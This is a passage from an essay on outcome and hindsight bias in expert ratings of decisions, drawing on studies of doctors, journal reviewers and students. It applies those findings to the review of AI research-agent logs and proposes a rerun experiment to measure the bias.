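The conflict is probably due mainly to the small number of comparisons, and the Iowa result is weak evidence that experts can ignore outcomes. The wording of the question is still worth testing, because evaluators can choose it. They could ask an expert "what would you have done next?" as well as "was this a good decision?" An experiment could randomly assign both the question and the outcome.

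Graber and colleagues later surveyed doctors about another real case, and this time the record stopped a few hours before the patient died of a perforated ulcer. Sixteen of 18 community doctors and all 16 academic doctors rated the care as below standard. So doctors can judge care harshly without reading about a death, although these doctors knew the survey was about malpractice and may have guessed that the case ended badly.

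Hindsight may also have affected the case summary used in this survey. Two physicians prepared it from the medical records and selected the decisions "most likely to influence patient outcome". They presumably knew that the patient had died, since they were working on a malpractice case about the death. Summarizing an agent log for reviewers could introduce the same problem. Even if the summary leaves out the result, knowing the result may have influenced which decisions the summarizer included.

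### Ratings with and without an outcome

Later studies in emergency medicine included doctors who were not told the outcome. In *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (2011), Gupta, Schriger and Tabas gave 587 emergency physicians six scenarios in which the quality of care ranged from poor to outstanding. Some physicians saw no outcomes, and the others saw a mixture of good and bad ones. In every scenario, ratings of the care were highest when the outcome was good and lowest when it was bad.

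The outcome shifted ratings of intermediate-quality care by about one step on a five-step scale, for example from average to good. The effect was smaller when the care was clearly good or clearly bad. Gupta and colleagues also found no sign that the bias was concentrated in particular reviewers, so removing a few of them from a panel probably wouldn't solve the problem.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, gave four of these scenarios to 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. For each scenario, a doctor saw a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The table shows the share of doctors who called the care adequate in three of the scenarios.

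| Case | Intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome | Bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the remaining case, a patient with a headache who received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest this was because the bad outcome was rare and the doctors recognized it as rare even after reading that it had happened.

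Gupta and colleagues found that good outcomes raised ratings by more than bad outcomes lowered them. A yes-or-no rating can hide part of this bias, because a good outcome can't raise approval much when most doctors already approve, and a bad one can't lower it much when few do. In the abdominal pain case, 84% of doctors approved of the care without knowing the outcome. The good outcome raised that share by only 4 points, while the bad one lowered it by 40. In the chest pain case, where only 8% approved without knowing the outcome, the good outcome had the larger effect. Together, the two studies suggest that experts are too generous after successes and too harsh after failures.

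The Dutch doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. In the abdominal pain case, the average estimate was 15% among those who saw no outcome and 32% among those who saw the bad one. Hindsight bias may therefore explain part of the fall in their ratings.

Years in practice made no difference to the bias in either study. The Dutch sample is not very representative, since only about one in five of the invited doctors took part. But according to St Emlyn's *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, Banham-Hall and Stevens found a similar pattern in another set of cases. Clinicians rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good when the patient recovered and poor when the patient died the next day. The outcome markedly affected ratings in two of the three cases.

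### How a bad ending changes the search for mistakes

Experts give harsher ratings after a failure, but the ratings don't show how experts justify them. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues examined written feedback as well as ratings. They gave six cases to 62 doctors in the Netherlands who supervise trainee family doctors. Each case had two plausible diagnoses, and the trainee considered only one. For example, a trainee treats a patient's shortness of breath as pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung. In one version the patient recovers on antibiotics, and in the other the patient gets worse because of a clot. Each supervisor read three cases with good outcomes and three with bad ones.

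The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average was a pass after a good ending and a fail after a bad one. Supervisors made 31% more negative points after bad endings than after good ones, and about the same number of positive points. Yet almost all of their feedback (97%) was about the trainee's process, and this share was slightly higher after bad endings. When the supervisors scored the trainees again after writing the feedback, the gap was the same.

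The supervisors gave reasons based on process and thought again before submitting their ratings, but the outcome still changed their scores. It therefore seems doubtful that evaluators could fix the problem by requiring reviewers to give reasons based on the agent's process or asking them to reconsider before submitting a rating.

But the gap doesn't show which score was right. The trainee had overlooked a diagnosis in both versions, and the bad ending drew attention to the mistake. Some supervisors who read about a recovery may not have noticed it, and for them the lower score might have been more accurate.

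Experts may also see mistakes that aren't there. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016) asked members of a society for improving diagnosis, all doctors, to identify cognitive biases in the reasoning in eight ambiguous cases. The doctors reported twice as many biases when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis. They also disagreed about whether biases were present, so it is hard to argue that the bad endings simply helped them notice real biases. People who read agent logs for failure modes such as "poor judgment" do much the same task.

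### Experts judging research

The closest parallel to reviewing an AI research agent is reviewing human research. In 2008 and 2009, reviewers for two orthopedic journals received one of two versions of a fabricated clinical trial report. The versions described identical methods, but only one reported that the treatment made a difference. Publication was recommended by 97.3% of the reviewers who got the positive version and 80.0% of those who got the null version. Reviewers of the positive version also gave the methods section a higher average score (8.24 compared with 7.53).

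The report contained deliberate errors, so this experiment can show which reviewers were more accurate. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the null version and 0.41 in the positive one. It seems that either the null result made reviewers more careful or the positive result made them less careful. A reviewer who knows that an agent's experiment succeeded may therefore miss real flaws in its design.

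Economists penalize null results too. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2024), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues asked researchers to evaluate studies that differed only in whether they found an effect. The researchers thought the studies with null results were 14 percentage points less likely to be published, and rated their quality 0.37 standard deviations lower. PhD students and journal editors penalized null results by similar amounts.

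Some of this may be reasonable, since a null result can be less important than a positive one and may really be harder to publish. But the researchers also thought the null studies had less precise estimates, when the precision was the same. That is a mistake about the study itself, which an evaluator would want to avoid when judging whether an agent's experiment was well designed.

### From case abstracts to agent logs

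Most of the doctors in these experiments read summaries far shorter than an agent log. Plaum and colleagues think a fuller record could make the bias worse, because a reviewer who knows the outcome can search for signs of it. Their example is a slight change on a heart tracing that looks meaningful only after the patient has had a heart attack. The equivalent in an agent log might be an odd value in an early results table that the agent passed over. The orthopedic reviewers had a whole manuscript and still showed a bias, so extra material doesn't remove it. However, none of these experiments varied the length of the record.

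UK hospitals have clinicians review patients' full case notes. Te (2022), in *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement*, reports moderate to high disagreement between clinicians who read the same notes. Much of this variation remained unexplained after Te accounted for characteristics of the reviewers and patients. Reviewers of agent logs will probably disagree a lot too, even if they aren't told the outcome.

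Doctors also agree on more standards than AI researchers do. The emergency medicine results suggest that this matters, because outcomes influenced judgments least when the care was clearly good or clearly bad. Many research decisions are debatable, such as how long to pursue an idea before dropping it, so outcomes may influence experts' ratings of them more. In the pilot example, a reviewer who works out how weak the small test was has a firm reason to criticize decision B, and is less easily swayed by what happened later than a reviewer who relies on a general impression.

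Written standards only partly protect against hindsight, because a reviewer can choose which standard to apply after learning the outcome. Hugh and Dekker describe a diabetic patient who lost a leg below the knee to an infection after a toenail operation. An expert for the patient called the surgeon negligent for not prescribing a particular antibiotic from the start, and cited a handbook that recommends it for diabetic foot infections. Hugh and Dekker reply that the advice applies to the later stages of such infections, and that different bacteria usually start them. One of the two gave an expert opinion in the case, so their account isn't neutral. A reviewer could similarly blame an agent for ignoring a published recommendation that only looks relevant because the experiment failed.

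The bias may be weaker for agent logs because less is at stake. A permanent injury arouses sympathy for the patient and a wish to hold someone responsible, while a failed experiment usually arouses neither. The 30-point shift among anesthesiologists is therefore a poor estimate for reviews of research agents. But the economists and orthopedic reviewers gave studies lower ratings for null results, even though nobody was hurt. A matched-case experiment with agent logs could measure the effect directly.

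Plaum and colleagues point out that hospitals are more likely to investigate cases that ended badly, so poor care goes unnoticed when the patient recovers. Evaluators who read mainly the logs of failed runs will likewise miss bad decisions that happened to work out. This gap is easier to fix for agents than for hospitals, because successful runs also leave logs and evaluators can read a random sample of them.

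## Hindsight: why a known result looks predictable

The Dutch emergency doctors in the abdominal pain case showed hindsight bias when they judged a bad outcome more likely after reading that it had happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff brought the bias to wide attention in the 1970s. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he says it arises because people don't realize how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world.

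### Two routes from the outcome to the rating

Baron and Hershey drew a diagram to separate hindsight bias from the effect they wanted to measure. It shows two ways an outcome can affect the rating of a decision. In the first, a reviewer who learns that an experiment failed comes to think that failure was likely, and therefore that the experiment was a poor choice. In the second, the failure lowers the rating directly, without changing the reviewer's view of the odds.

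The two routes can be written as a sum. Let R(p, o) be the rating, where o is the outcome (s for success, f for failure) and p is the chance of success that the reviewer thinks the decision had when the agent made it. Let p_s and p_f be the reviewer's values of p after learning of a success and a failure. Then

R(p_s, s) − R(p_f, f) = [R(p_s, s) − R(p_f, s)] + [R(p_f, s) − R(p_f, f)].

The first bracket is the outcome's effect through the probability, and the second is its direct effect. Baron and Hershey stated the odds so that p_s and p_f would be equal, which makes the first bracket zero. Reviewers of agent logs are rarely given the odds, so both brackets can add to the gap.

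Hindsight bias distorts a reviewer's estimate of how likely a result was, while outcome bias distorts the reviewer's rating of the decision. A reviewer can have the first without the second, for example by deciding that an experiment was always likely to fail but was quick enough to be worth trying. In 1988 Baron and Hershey thought that hindsight bias probably distorted ratings of decisions, but noted that nobody had shown it. They described one piece of evidence against it, from the study of nurses and the bed rail. Nurses who read that the patient fell thought a fall had been more likely and held their colleague more responsible, but among nurses who read the same ending, the two judgments had no significant correlation. In that study, the outcome may have influenced judgments of responsibility more directly than through hindsight bias, although one weak correlation doesn't settle it.

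### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words, such as an account of the war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage stopped before the war ended, and the questionnaire listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each. Four other groups did the same, but their passage had an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. For three of these groups, the sentence was false.

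| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this ending happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, and ran two of the four events twice with different students. This gave 24 comparisons like those in the table. In all 24, students thought an ending more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The extra sentence roughly doubled the odds they gave that ending, and had the most influence on endings that other students thought unlikely. Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending called it certain, so hindsight bias makes a known result look more likely than it was but rarely makes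 it look inevitable.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome. Their ratings depended on which ending they had read.

| Fact in the passage | No ending | British victory | Gurkha victory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| The enemy was hard even to find in the mountains | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |
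| The campaign "was not glorious" | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |

Each average comes from only about 16 students, so the individual figures are rough, but Fischhoff found the same kind of dependence for every event. The ending changed which facts students picked out as relevant but had little effect on how relevant they found the facts as a whole.

Fischhoff admits that the first experiment doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Nobody knows the true probability of a British victory, and someone who learns how a war ended may reasonably learn something about wars of that kind. The other two experiments avoid this problem by asking what people would think without knowing the ending. In the second, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as if they didn't know it. They still put the probability of that ending 9.2 points above the estimates of students who really didn't know it. In the third,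 94 students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't.

A reviewer who asks what an agent should have expected must work out how things looked to someone who didn't know the result, much as the students in the third experiment had to.

### The size of the effect

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average of 0.39 standard deviations. An earlier review by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of r = 0.17. The two figures are closer than they look. If the groups are of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to

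d = 2 × 0.17 / √(1 − 0.17²) ≈ 0.35.

The effects behind both averages vary widely. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, and a log is more like a case history. But they also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones, so the lower stakes of a failed experiment are no reason to expect weaker hindsight bias, even though they might weaken the outcome's direct effect on ratings.

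FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's second experiment and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60. One failure is *Hindsight Bias*, in which Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The effect pooled across all their comparisons was only 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, may not be independent, because its title and its summary of the result nearly match those of Seda and colleagues.

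The bias is probably real, given how many studies have found it. But most of the studies in the 2004 review were published, and journals are more likely to publish positive results, so 0.39 may be too high. The Brazilian result also suggests that the bias may not appear with every group or every kind of material.

### The pilot example in hindsight

In the pilot example, the agent drops a hypothesis after a null result on a small dataset (decision B). If a larger test later proved the hypothesis right, a reviewer would see the dataset size in the log as an obvious warning that the agent ignored. If the larger test proved it wrong, the same line would look like a sign of efficiency, because the agent put very little effort into an idea that led nowhere. Students who read the Gurkha passage likewise found different facts important depending on the ending they had read.

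Hindsight can also change the numbers. The agent had reason to give the hypothesis even odds at the start, and a null result from the weak test lowered its probability to 0.42. Suppose that knowing the truth doubles the odds a reviewer thinks the agent should have given it, as an ending did on average for Fischhoff's students. A reviewer who knows the hypothesis was right would then put the starting odds at 2 to 1 in favor, and one who knows it was wrong would put them at 2 to 1 against. After the null result, the probability that the hypothesis is true would be

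reviewer who knows it was right: 2 × 0.70 / (2 × 0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 0.60

reviewer who knows it was wrong: 0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 0.27.

The first reviewer thinks the agent gave up on an idea that was probably true, and the second thinks the idea was unlikely to be true. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, so checking their arithmetic wouldn't reveal the bias. It is in the starting odds, which are a matter of judgment.

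The 30% chance that the small test would detect a true effect can shift in the same way. That figure depends on how large an effect the agent should have expected, and the larger test shows how large the effect was. If it was tiny, a reviewer may conclude that the small test never had much chance of detecting it, even though the agent had good reason to expect a larger effect.

The outcome could still affect the ratings directly, even if both reviewers accepted the probability of 0.42. The first reviewer might mark decision B down simply because it made the agent miss a real discovery. Giving reviewers agreed odds would therefore address hindsight bias but only part of outcome bias, as Baron and Hershey's experiments showed.

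### Warnings and instructions to ignore the result

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers about the bias or ask them to set the result aside. Fischhoff tested such instructions in his second and third experiments. The average shift was 10.8 points without an instruction, 9.2 when students had to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and 8.7 when they had to answer for others who didn't know it. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

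Hugh and Dekker reviewed remedies for hindsight bias that lawyers and medical experts might use in negligence cases. Citing three studies, they conclude that urging people to avoid the bias doesn't work. In the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. This comparison is imperfect because it combines good remedies with bad ones, and because researchers may be more likely to test a remedy on material that produces a strong bias. It still suggests that no remedy in common use by 2004 had a large and reliable effect.

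Fischhoff proposed that as soon as people learn an outcome, they fit it into what they already know. The facts then seem to mean something different, so people can't easily return to their earlier view. Telling them to ignore the outcome can work only if they can separate it from the rest of what they know.

Experts sometimes supply facts that the record doesn't contain. Hugh and Dekker quote a claims summary in which a professor assumed that a patient's neurological problem "must have been observable" when the defendant examined him, although the clinical notes didn't mention it. Agent logs offer some protection against this mistake because they record what the tools returned. If a reviewer says that the agent missed a sign, evaluators can require the reviewer to quote the line where it appears. But the reviewer could still quote a line that looks important only because the result is known.

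The wording of a review can also reveal hindsight bias. Hugh and Dekker mention that Cook and Woods, two researchers on human error, treat the phrase "it should have been obvious" as diagnostic of the bias. Evaluators could easily search reviewers' comments for such phrases. But a careful reviewer may avoid them and still have the bias, and sometimes a problem really was obvious.

### Listing ways the result could have been different

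Another remedy is to have reviewers consider why other outcomes might have occurred. Arkes and colleagues tested this in 1988 on neuropsychologists, who read a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct and estimated the probability they would have given it without knowing. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down one reason why each of the three diagnoses might be correct. Arkes later explained, in a passage that Hugh and Dekker quote, that a known outcome brings to mind the causes that could have led to it, so thinking about another outcome should bring its causes to mind as well.

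In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either 2 or 10 thoughts about how an event might have turned out otherwise. Those who listed 2 showed no significant hindsight bias, but listing 10 increased the bias. The researchers' explanation is that people found it hard to think of 10 and took the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have gone any other way.

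Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, tested this explanation with a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing 12 thoughts again increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend reversed. This supports the explanation and suggests a particular risk for expert reviewers, who seldom blame their own ignorance. If they struggle to fill a long list, they may become more certain that the result was predictable.

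Hugh and Dekker think that considering alternatives works better than a warning, but they cite a study suggesting that it helps judges less than jurors. They also mention that asking mock jurors to consider what a verdict would do to the defendant's career and personal life has worked. That method has no obvious equivalent for an AI agent. Hugh and Dekker think hindsight bias can never be eliminated, and they recommend teaching experts and judges about it so that courts can allow for it.

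They also report Dekker's earlier, more favorable view of hindsight, that it helps people prepare for future failures and perhaps prevent them. An engineer who wants to stop an agent from repeating a mistake may not care whether the mistake was foreseeable, but an evaluator rating the agent's decision has to care.

For agent logs, it seems worth trying to ask reviewers for two ways the result could have been different. In the pilot example, a reviewer who knows that the hypothesis was right could write down two reasons why it might have been wrong. This takes a minute or two. It changes how probable the reviewer thinks the result was, but none of these studies shows that it reduces the outcome's direct effect on the rating. The studies also didn't use records as long as an agent log.

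### Hindsight bias in language models

A language model can answer a question with no memory of having answered it before, which makes it possible to compare foresight and hindsight in the same judge. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 short everyday situations from a public dataset, each with two possible results, and put every question in a separate conversation. The study, from November 2026, had three conditions that bear on hindsight:

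- Foresight: the model reads the situation and estimates how likely a result is.
- Reconstruction: the model also learns that the result happened, and estimates how likely it would have seemed beforehand.
- Reconstruction with an instruction: the prompt also tells the model to set the result aside and judge "from the situation alone".

Jhang tested for hindsight bias in four setups: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and at high reasoning effort. With the instruction, none of them showed it. All four gave estimates slightly below their foresight estimates, by an average of 1.94 points for Flash at low effort and 3.97 points for Flash at high effort. Fischhoff's students, given a similar instruction, gave estimates that were 9.2 points too high.

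Without the instruction to ignore the result, estimates were 3.93 points higher for Sonnet and 0.85 points higher for Flash at high effort. Even then, Flash's estimates were about 3 points below foresight. For that model, the request to think back to before the result may have lowered the estimates more than the request to ignore it.

These effects are small. Jhang had set 5 points in advance as the smallest shift that would matter and had planned to test only for upward shifts, so the downward ones are descriptive. The effects also depend on the form of the answer. When Flash at high effort gave five weighted estimates instead of one, its average went from 3.99 points below foresight to 0.54 above. The public dataset may also have been in the models' training data.

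Other studies that Jhang cites are less reassuring. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that information about later events shifted language models' judgments of clinical timelines, consistent with hindsight bias. Li and colleagues (2026) found limits to how well models can simulate ignorance of events before their training cutoff. An agent log is more like a clinical timeline than a two-sentence situation, because in both, later entries can change how earlier ones look. So Jhang's result is not good evidence that a model could read a whole log and ignore its ending. It also concerns only probability estimates, and a model could estimate the odds correctly and still let the outcome affect its rating of a decision.

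### Predictions recorded before the result

Reviewers sometimes say they would have expected a result, but no one can check this from memory because people can misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study of this. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not happened.

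Many events that the participants had called very unlikely did happen. Yet of the events they remembered calling unlikely, they thought almost none had happened. The researchers could detect this only because they had kept the original answers.

Hindsight bias in a particular case is the probability someone assigns to the result afterwards minus the probability they would have assigned beforehand. Memory can't provide the earlier probability, so measuring the bias requires a prediction recorded before the result was known. The survey in the shadow evaluation study provides this kind of baseline for the agents' papers as a whole. For a baseline on a single decision, forecasters need a narrower question and the information the agent had when it chose. The agent's own forecasts can also help if the log contains them.

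One group of experts can make the forecasts and another can review the log later. Fischhoff compared separate groups, and evaluators can do the same by finding experts who haven't heard how the run ended. Evaluators should ask for reasons as well as probabilities, because hindsight changes which facts seem important. In the pilot example, several experts could read the log as far as decision B, estimate the chance that the hypothesis is true, and list the facts for and against dropping it. Suppose a reviewer who knows that the hypothesis was right then says that the small dataset was an obvious warning. The criticism is fair if most of the experts listed the small dataset as a reason to keep going. If hardly any did, the warning wasn't obvious, at least to experts in the agent's position. They may still all have missed a real flaw, because what people expect can differ from what the evidence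 justifies.

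## How much a result should change a judgment, and how to measure the excess

Some of the difference between ratings of successful and failed runs may be justified, because an outcome can be evidence about the decision behind it. Baron and Hershey think that if all anyone knows about a decision is that it ended in a space-shuttle accident, it is reasonable to start by suspecting that the decision was bad. To measure outcome bias, evaluators therefore have to work out how much the outcome should have changed the rating and subtract that from how much it did.

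### When a result is fair evidence

An outcome can be evidence of actor information, which is what the decision maker knew and the judge doesn't. Baron and Hershey think outcomes are most useful when the decision maker knew much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead.

An outcome can also show how likely success was, as a red card from the mystery deck did in Baron and Hershey's card experiment. But this information helps only with later choices of the same kind. The player didn't know the result when choosing the deck, so the result can't make that choice better or worse.

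Some of the surgery cases in Baron and Hershey's Experiment 4 illustrate the difference. One study at the hospital put the risk of death at 12%, another put it at 4%, and there was no reason to prefer either. A judge who gives the two studies equal weight will put the risk at 8%. A death is three times as likely if the 12% figure is right, so after a death the judge should give that figure a probability of 75% and put the risk at

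0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 4% = 10%.

After a successful operation, the estimate falls slightly, to about 7.8%. The outcome is informative about the operation, but the physician had only the two studies when deciding, so the decision was equally good either way. Students still rated the decision lower after a death. The bias in these cases did not differ significantly from that in the cases with a stated risk of 8%.

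A failed experiment may show a research agent that a method doesn't suit a certain kind of data, which is worth knowing before the next run. The failure counts against the original choice only if the agent could have known this when it chose.

### What a log leaves out

An agent log contains far more actor information than most medical records, because it includes the documents and tool outputs the agent received. But it may lack some of the reasoning. A model can work out part of an answer without writing it down, and the reasons it writes are not always the ones behind its choice. The log also doesn't list what the model learned in training. If an agent drops a method with a one-line explanation, it may have drawn on sound knowledge that the method fails on small datasets, or it may have guessed.

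A successful result is some evidence that the reasoning an agent left out of its log was sound. This matters when reviewers are judging the quality of the agent's thinking. It matters little when they are judging whether the choice was good given the available evidence, because they can weigh that evidence themselves.

An agent's success is probably weak evidence that it had good reason to expect success, because agents judge their own work poorly. In benchmark experiments, Kirgis and colleagues found that frontier models succeed more often than they used to but are still poor at telling which tasks they succeeded at. In the shadow evaluation study, the agents' internal reviews mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright.

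The pilot example shows the difference between being right and having reason to think so. The larger test can prove that the dropped hypothesis was true, but that result bears on decision B only if a true hypothesis would have left a trace the agent could have noticed. Suppose a true hypothesis leaves a visible hint in the small test's raw output 30% of the time, and a false one never does. A reviewer who learns that the hypothesis was true, and who hasn't looked at the raw output, should think there is a 30% chance that the agent missed a hint.

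The raw output is in the log, so the reviewer can check it for a hint of how the larger test would turn out. After that check, the test's result provides no further evidence about the decision. A bad result is a good reason to look again, but not to lower the rating if there was no hint to find. Reviewers should look just as hard when the result is good, or they will find more mistakes in the failed runs simply because they searched them more thoroughly.

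### How far the rating should move

When the log leaves real doubt about a decision, Bayes' rule says how much the outcome should count. Suppose that good decisions lead to success 40% of the time and poor ones 20% of the time, and that a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the decision was good. The probability that it was good is then

after success: 0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.67

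after failure: 0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.43.

A success doubles the odds that the decision was good, and a failure reduces them by a quarter. How much this changes the probability depends on the reviewer's estimate before seeing the result.

| Probability that the decision was good, from the log alone | After success | After failure | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
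| 50% | 67% | 43% | 24 points |
| 90% | 95% | 87% | 8 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A reviewer who is already 90% confident after reading the log can learn little more from the outcome. If the log leaves no doubt, the outcome should not change the rating at all.

The success rates matter as much as the starting point. The 40% and 20% above suit a decision that has a large effect on the result. A research run's result may depend on dozens of decisions, so getting one of them right might raise the chance of success only from 29% to 31%. A reviewer who starts at 50% should then move to 52% after a success or 49% after a failure. A reviewer who marks down a routine mid-run choice because the final paper was rejected is almost certainly overreacting.

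Psychologists have disagreed about this kind of inference. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, reports that Hershey and Baron's *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) criticized research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that since A leads to B and B happened, A must have happened too.

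A success alone doesn't show that a decision was probably good. In the table, a reviewer who starts with a 10% probability that the decision was good should still think it was probably poor after seeing a success. But the success should raise that probability, as long as good decisions succeed more often than poor ones. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge decisions by their outcomes without asking whether doing so is a bias. That may be true, but evaluators need to answer that question if they want accurate ratings.

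### Why a correlation doesn't show bias

One apparent way to detect outcome bias is to check whether successful runs get better ratings for their decisions. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of data this check would need, from more than 16,000 runs by 21 models on 320 tasks in areas such as finance, travel and office work. An outcome grader scored what each run achieved. A separate AI judge, the process grader, scored every turn for goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. The process score is the average over all turns.

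Process scores correlated with task success (r = 0.466) and differed by 0.945 standard deviations between successful and failed runs. That difference is within the range of the outcome bias that Aiyer and colleagues found in the heart surgery case. But according to its instructions, the process grader receives the task, the scoring rubrics and "the conversation up to the current step". For most turns it therefore couldn't see how the run ended, and its instructions don't include the verdict.

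A correlation of this size can arise without any bias, because good work tends to succeed. Suppose a judge who never sees outcomes labels every run correctly, and half of the runs are well conducted. If the well-conducted runs succeed 73% of the time and the others 27% of the time, the judge's labels will have a correlation of 0.46 with success.

There are other innocent explanations. Hard tasks probably lower both the process score and the task score, and strong models raise both. The turn in which the agent delivers its answer also counts toward both scores. The model that wrote most of the rubrics had the reference solution, so a turn can lose process points for the same error that makes the answer wrong. For example, the rubric for one finance task penalizes joining files on the wrong columns.

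Wu and colleagues present the correlation as a sign that their process scores are valid. This is reasonable, since a process score unrelated to success would be more worrying. But the correlation doesn't rule out bias, because a grader may be able to guess from the later turns how a run is going.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly. It compares audits of benchmark tasks that use agents' logs with audits that don't, and checks whether the most serious flags from the logs fall mainly on tasks that the agent failed. On most of the benchmarks they did not, which is good evidence that the flags don't simply track failure. There could still be a milder bias, because an auditor who is somewhat quicker to flag failed tasks would also flag many that the agent passed. If failed tasks do get more flags, they may really have more faults,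 since nobody assigned the outcomes at random.

### The measured gap and the justified gap

A better test compares ratings of the same decision after different outcomes. For a given prefix, the measured gap is

G = mean rating after success − mean rating after failure.

The prefix has to include the decision, so that both groups of reviewers rate the same choice, made on the same information. Let J be the justified gap, the difference the outcomes would make to the rating of a reviewer who used them correctly. The outcome bias is G − J.

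Suppose reviewers use a scale from 1 to 7. They give 6 to a decision they are sure was good and 2 to one they are sure was poor. When they are unsure, they choose a number in between, in proportion to the probability that the decision was good. With the success rates of 40% and 20%, J is 0.95 points if reviewers are 50% sure the decision was good after reading the log, and 0.31 points if they are 90% sure. If the measured gap is 1.5 points, the bias is 0.55 points in the first case and 1.19 points in the second, where the log leaves less doubt.

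To estimate J, evaluators could ask experts who haven't seen the outcome how likely it is that the decision was good, and how often good and poor decisions of that kind succeed. The answers are guesses, so the estimate will be rough.

Another check doesn't need J. Before learning the outcome, a consistent reviewer's rating should equal the average of the ratings they would give after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the 50% example, the overall chance of success is 30%, and

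0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 43% ≈ 50%.

When most runs fail, a success is more surprising than a failure, so it should raise the rating by more than a failure lowers it. Reviewers who know that most runs fail but react more strongly to failures are making a mistake, whatever the true value of J. Reviewers who pass this check could still be overreacting to both outcomes, with the two reactions in the right proportion.

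This check requires ratings made without knowing the outcome, such as those Damnjanović and colleagues collected from parents. The parents' average rating was 2.58 after a bad outcome, 3.44 with no outcome given and 4.19 after a good one. On average, good and bad outcomes had almost equal effects, but the effects varied a lot between decisions.

| Decision that parents rated | Change after a good outcome | Change after a bad outcome |
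| --- | --- | --- |
| Recreational sports | +1.59 | −0.76 |
| Applying for first grade | +0.63 | −1.15 |
| Car sickness | +0.44 | −1.39 |
| Vaccination | +0.39 | −0.11 |

Results from the sports decision alone would suggest that good outcomes distort ratings more than bad ones do, but results from the car sickness decision alone would suggest the opposite. An experiment on agent logs should therefore use several prefixes.

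The no-outcome rating is a baseline, but it isn't necessarily correct. The students in Baron and Hershey's study overrated the X-ray whatever the outcome, and experts who see only a prefix of the log can share a mistake too.

### A proposed rerun experiment

Evaluators can return an agent to the same point and let it continue again, which isn't possible in medicine. The design below is a proposal, and no one is known to have run such a study.

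1. Choose several prefixes, each ending just after a decision, and save the agent's full state at that point, including its files and working history.
2. Rerun the agent from each saved state until real successes and real failures have both occurred.
3. Randomly assign experts to read the prefix with a success, with a failure or with no outcome.
4. Ask each expert to rate decision quality before asking anything else about the outcome.

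The last step guards against a problem in the study by Aiyer and colleagues, whose participants had to answer a question about the outcome before giving their rating.

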